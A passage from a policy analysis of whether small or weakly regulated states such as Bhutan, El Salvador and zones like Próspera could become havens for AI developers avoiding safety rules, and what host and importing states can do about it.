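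El Salvador charges technology companies no tax on income, capital gains or imports. Human Progress' advocacy newsletter *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* praises the country as one of four "safe harbors" for AI.

Nobody seems to have documented an AI developer moving to a low-capacity state to escape safety rules. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence about the future, because states' offers to attract developers are recent and companies can register abroad quietly.

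The nearest precedent is in medicine. Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Minicircle, an American biotechnology company, has offered an experimental gene therapy there. A similar zone could appeal to an AI company that wants to test a medical system on patients, since testing needs far less equipment than training a model.

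### Bhutan's data centres

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than 800,000 people, is a harder case because it offers something valuable that is unrelated to weak rules. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its prime minister presented clean hydropower as a basis for AI infrastructure, along with Gelephu Mindfulness City, a planned economic zone near the Indian border, according to the national broadcaster BBS (2026). In July the zone's authority signed a letter of intent with SATO Technologies, a Canadian company, to explore an AI campus there. The city's target is more than 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2035, according to The Bhutanese's *GMCA and SATO sign LoI for renewable energy-powered AI data center campus* (2026).

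This target is enormous for Bhutan. A 1,125-megawatt dam that the World Bank (2026) is helping to finance will supply about a third of the country's generation, so the total will equal roughly three such dams. Three gigawatts of data centres would use nearly all of that even if the dams ran at full power all year, and Himalayan rivers run low in winter. The plan therefore depends on Bhutan's wider ambition to reach 25 gigawatts of capacity by 2040. Equipping even one 100-megawatt centre would cost more than the country's annual economic output of about $3 billion, so foreigners would have to pay for most of it.

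Bhutan's electricity has already attracted computing. Bitdeer, a Bitcoin-mining company, runs about 30,000 machines at one Bhutanese site and opened a second in April 2025, according to *Bhutan Data Center Market* by Baxtel, an industry directory. But when Bitdeer needed 65 megawatts to run Nvidia's latest systems for its AI business, it signed a ten-year lease in Johor, Malaysia, in September 2026. Bitdeer's reasons aren't public, but Johor is next to Singapore, which has undersea cables and customers. The Bhutan Live's *Bhutan Unveils $450 Million Data Center Plan to Power Its Digital Future* lists high bandwidth costs and a shortage of IT staff among Bhutan's obstacles. Bhutan's national AI platform will at first run on foreign companies' models, as Shareef notes.

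None of this makes Bhutan a haven. The companies would be coming for the electricity, and Gelephu has adopted much of Singapore's common law, a system few investors would choose if they wanted to avoid the courts. The risk is in the terms Bhutan has yet to negotiate. The official quoted by The Bhutanese said that a data centre might go in Gelephu or elsewhere "depending on the fiscal and legal benefits". If those benefits included a promise not to ask who uses the computers, a company might choose Bhutan for that reason.

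A conflict of interest adds to the risk. Druk Holding & Investments, which manages the state's companies, has proposed renting AI computing to international clients and governments, according to The Bhutanese's *DHI proposes AI Data Center powered entirely by renewable energy*. The state would be inspecting a business that it owned and that needed customers. *Gambling to develop* (Yusuf, 2026) describes Bhutan's development strategy, which also includes cryptocurrencies and tourism, as resting on risky assumptions. A government that relied this heavily on the project would find it hard to turn away a paying customer.

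### Defences and what they cost the host

A host's own conditions are the cheapest defence. Before connecting a data centre to the grid, the government can require the operator to:

- identify every customer that rents more than a set number of chips;
- report large training runs before they start;
- comply with the exporting country's controls on the chips;
- accept inspections, and disconnection if it breaks these terms.

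An official can check much of this without understanding the models. The electricity meter shows whether the chips are busy, and the customer list shows who is paying for them, though neither shows what the computers are doing. In July 2025, Malaysia adopted a related rule requiring permits to export American AI chips.

Some tenants will refuse, and the host will lose their business. On the figures above, a customer check costing an operator $1 million a year would hardly influence where it put a $4 billion centre, so most of the lost tenants would be ones that want secrecy. The gain from hosting may also be smaller than it looks. If a country already exports its electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and a data centre pays 6, then supplying a 100-megawatt centre instead earns less than $9 million a year extra, plus any taxes and jobs the centre brings.

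Promises not to change the rules are more dangerous than light rules, because a government can tighten a light rule once it learns more. In FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), Argentine civil society organisations complain that the Súper RIGI investment regime would protect investors for 30 years and neutralise state control. A government that breaks such a promise may also face a large claim. After Honduras's congress repealed the law behind zones like Próspera in 2022, the company that runs Próspera filed a claim against the country for almost $11 billion, roughly a third of its annual output. A government that has to offer stability could limit the promise to taxes so that it can still change safety rules.

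For company registration, the main defence is a register that names the people who ultimately own and control each company, with a local representative who can receive legal notices. Argentina's bill requires some humans to answer for an automated company, but FARN and its partners say the wider reform would make it harder to tell who the real owners are. A host that keeps an accurate register loses the fees of companies that want to hide their owners. In the invented example, those fees were $5 million a year, a significant loss for a very small state.

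Neighbouring states can agree on a minimum to avoid undercutting each other. If a company is going to build in one of two neighbouring states anyway, and each offers a tax holiday worth $10 million, the state it chooses ends up $10 million worse off than if neither had made an offer. A regional body could hold both to the same minimum, but a poor member might be giving up its only advantage. The minimum also would not bind countries outside the region, such as Malaysia, whose state of Johor competes with Bhutan for data centres.

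The global minimum tax also tried to deal with countries that did not join. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax, and that other countries could collect the difference if a haven charged less. A haven gains nothing by undercutting under this rule, because another government takes what the company saves. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main provisions, which left a large gap in the scheme, since most leading AI companies are based in the United States.

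Importing states can also set conditions for access to their markets, as the European ports did. This works best against companies that need those markets. Fraud rings can operate without permission, so stopping them depends on banks, telephone companies and police.

Blacklisting a whole country can do it serious harm. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries whose controls fall short. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output. Honest local companies suffer along with the launderers, even when the country became a haven only because it lacked inspectors. European port officials decide whether to detain a ship based on the condition of the ship itself, so a sound ship with a poorly ranked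 flag can still unload. Importing states could treat AI the same way, by testing the product or checking the company, so that a good developer in a weak state could keep its customers.
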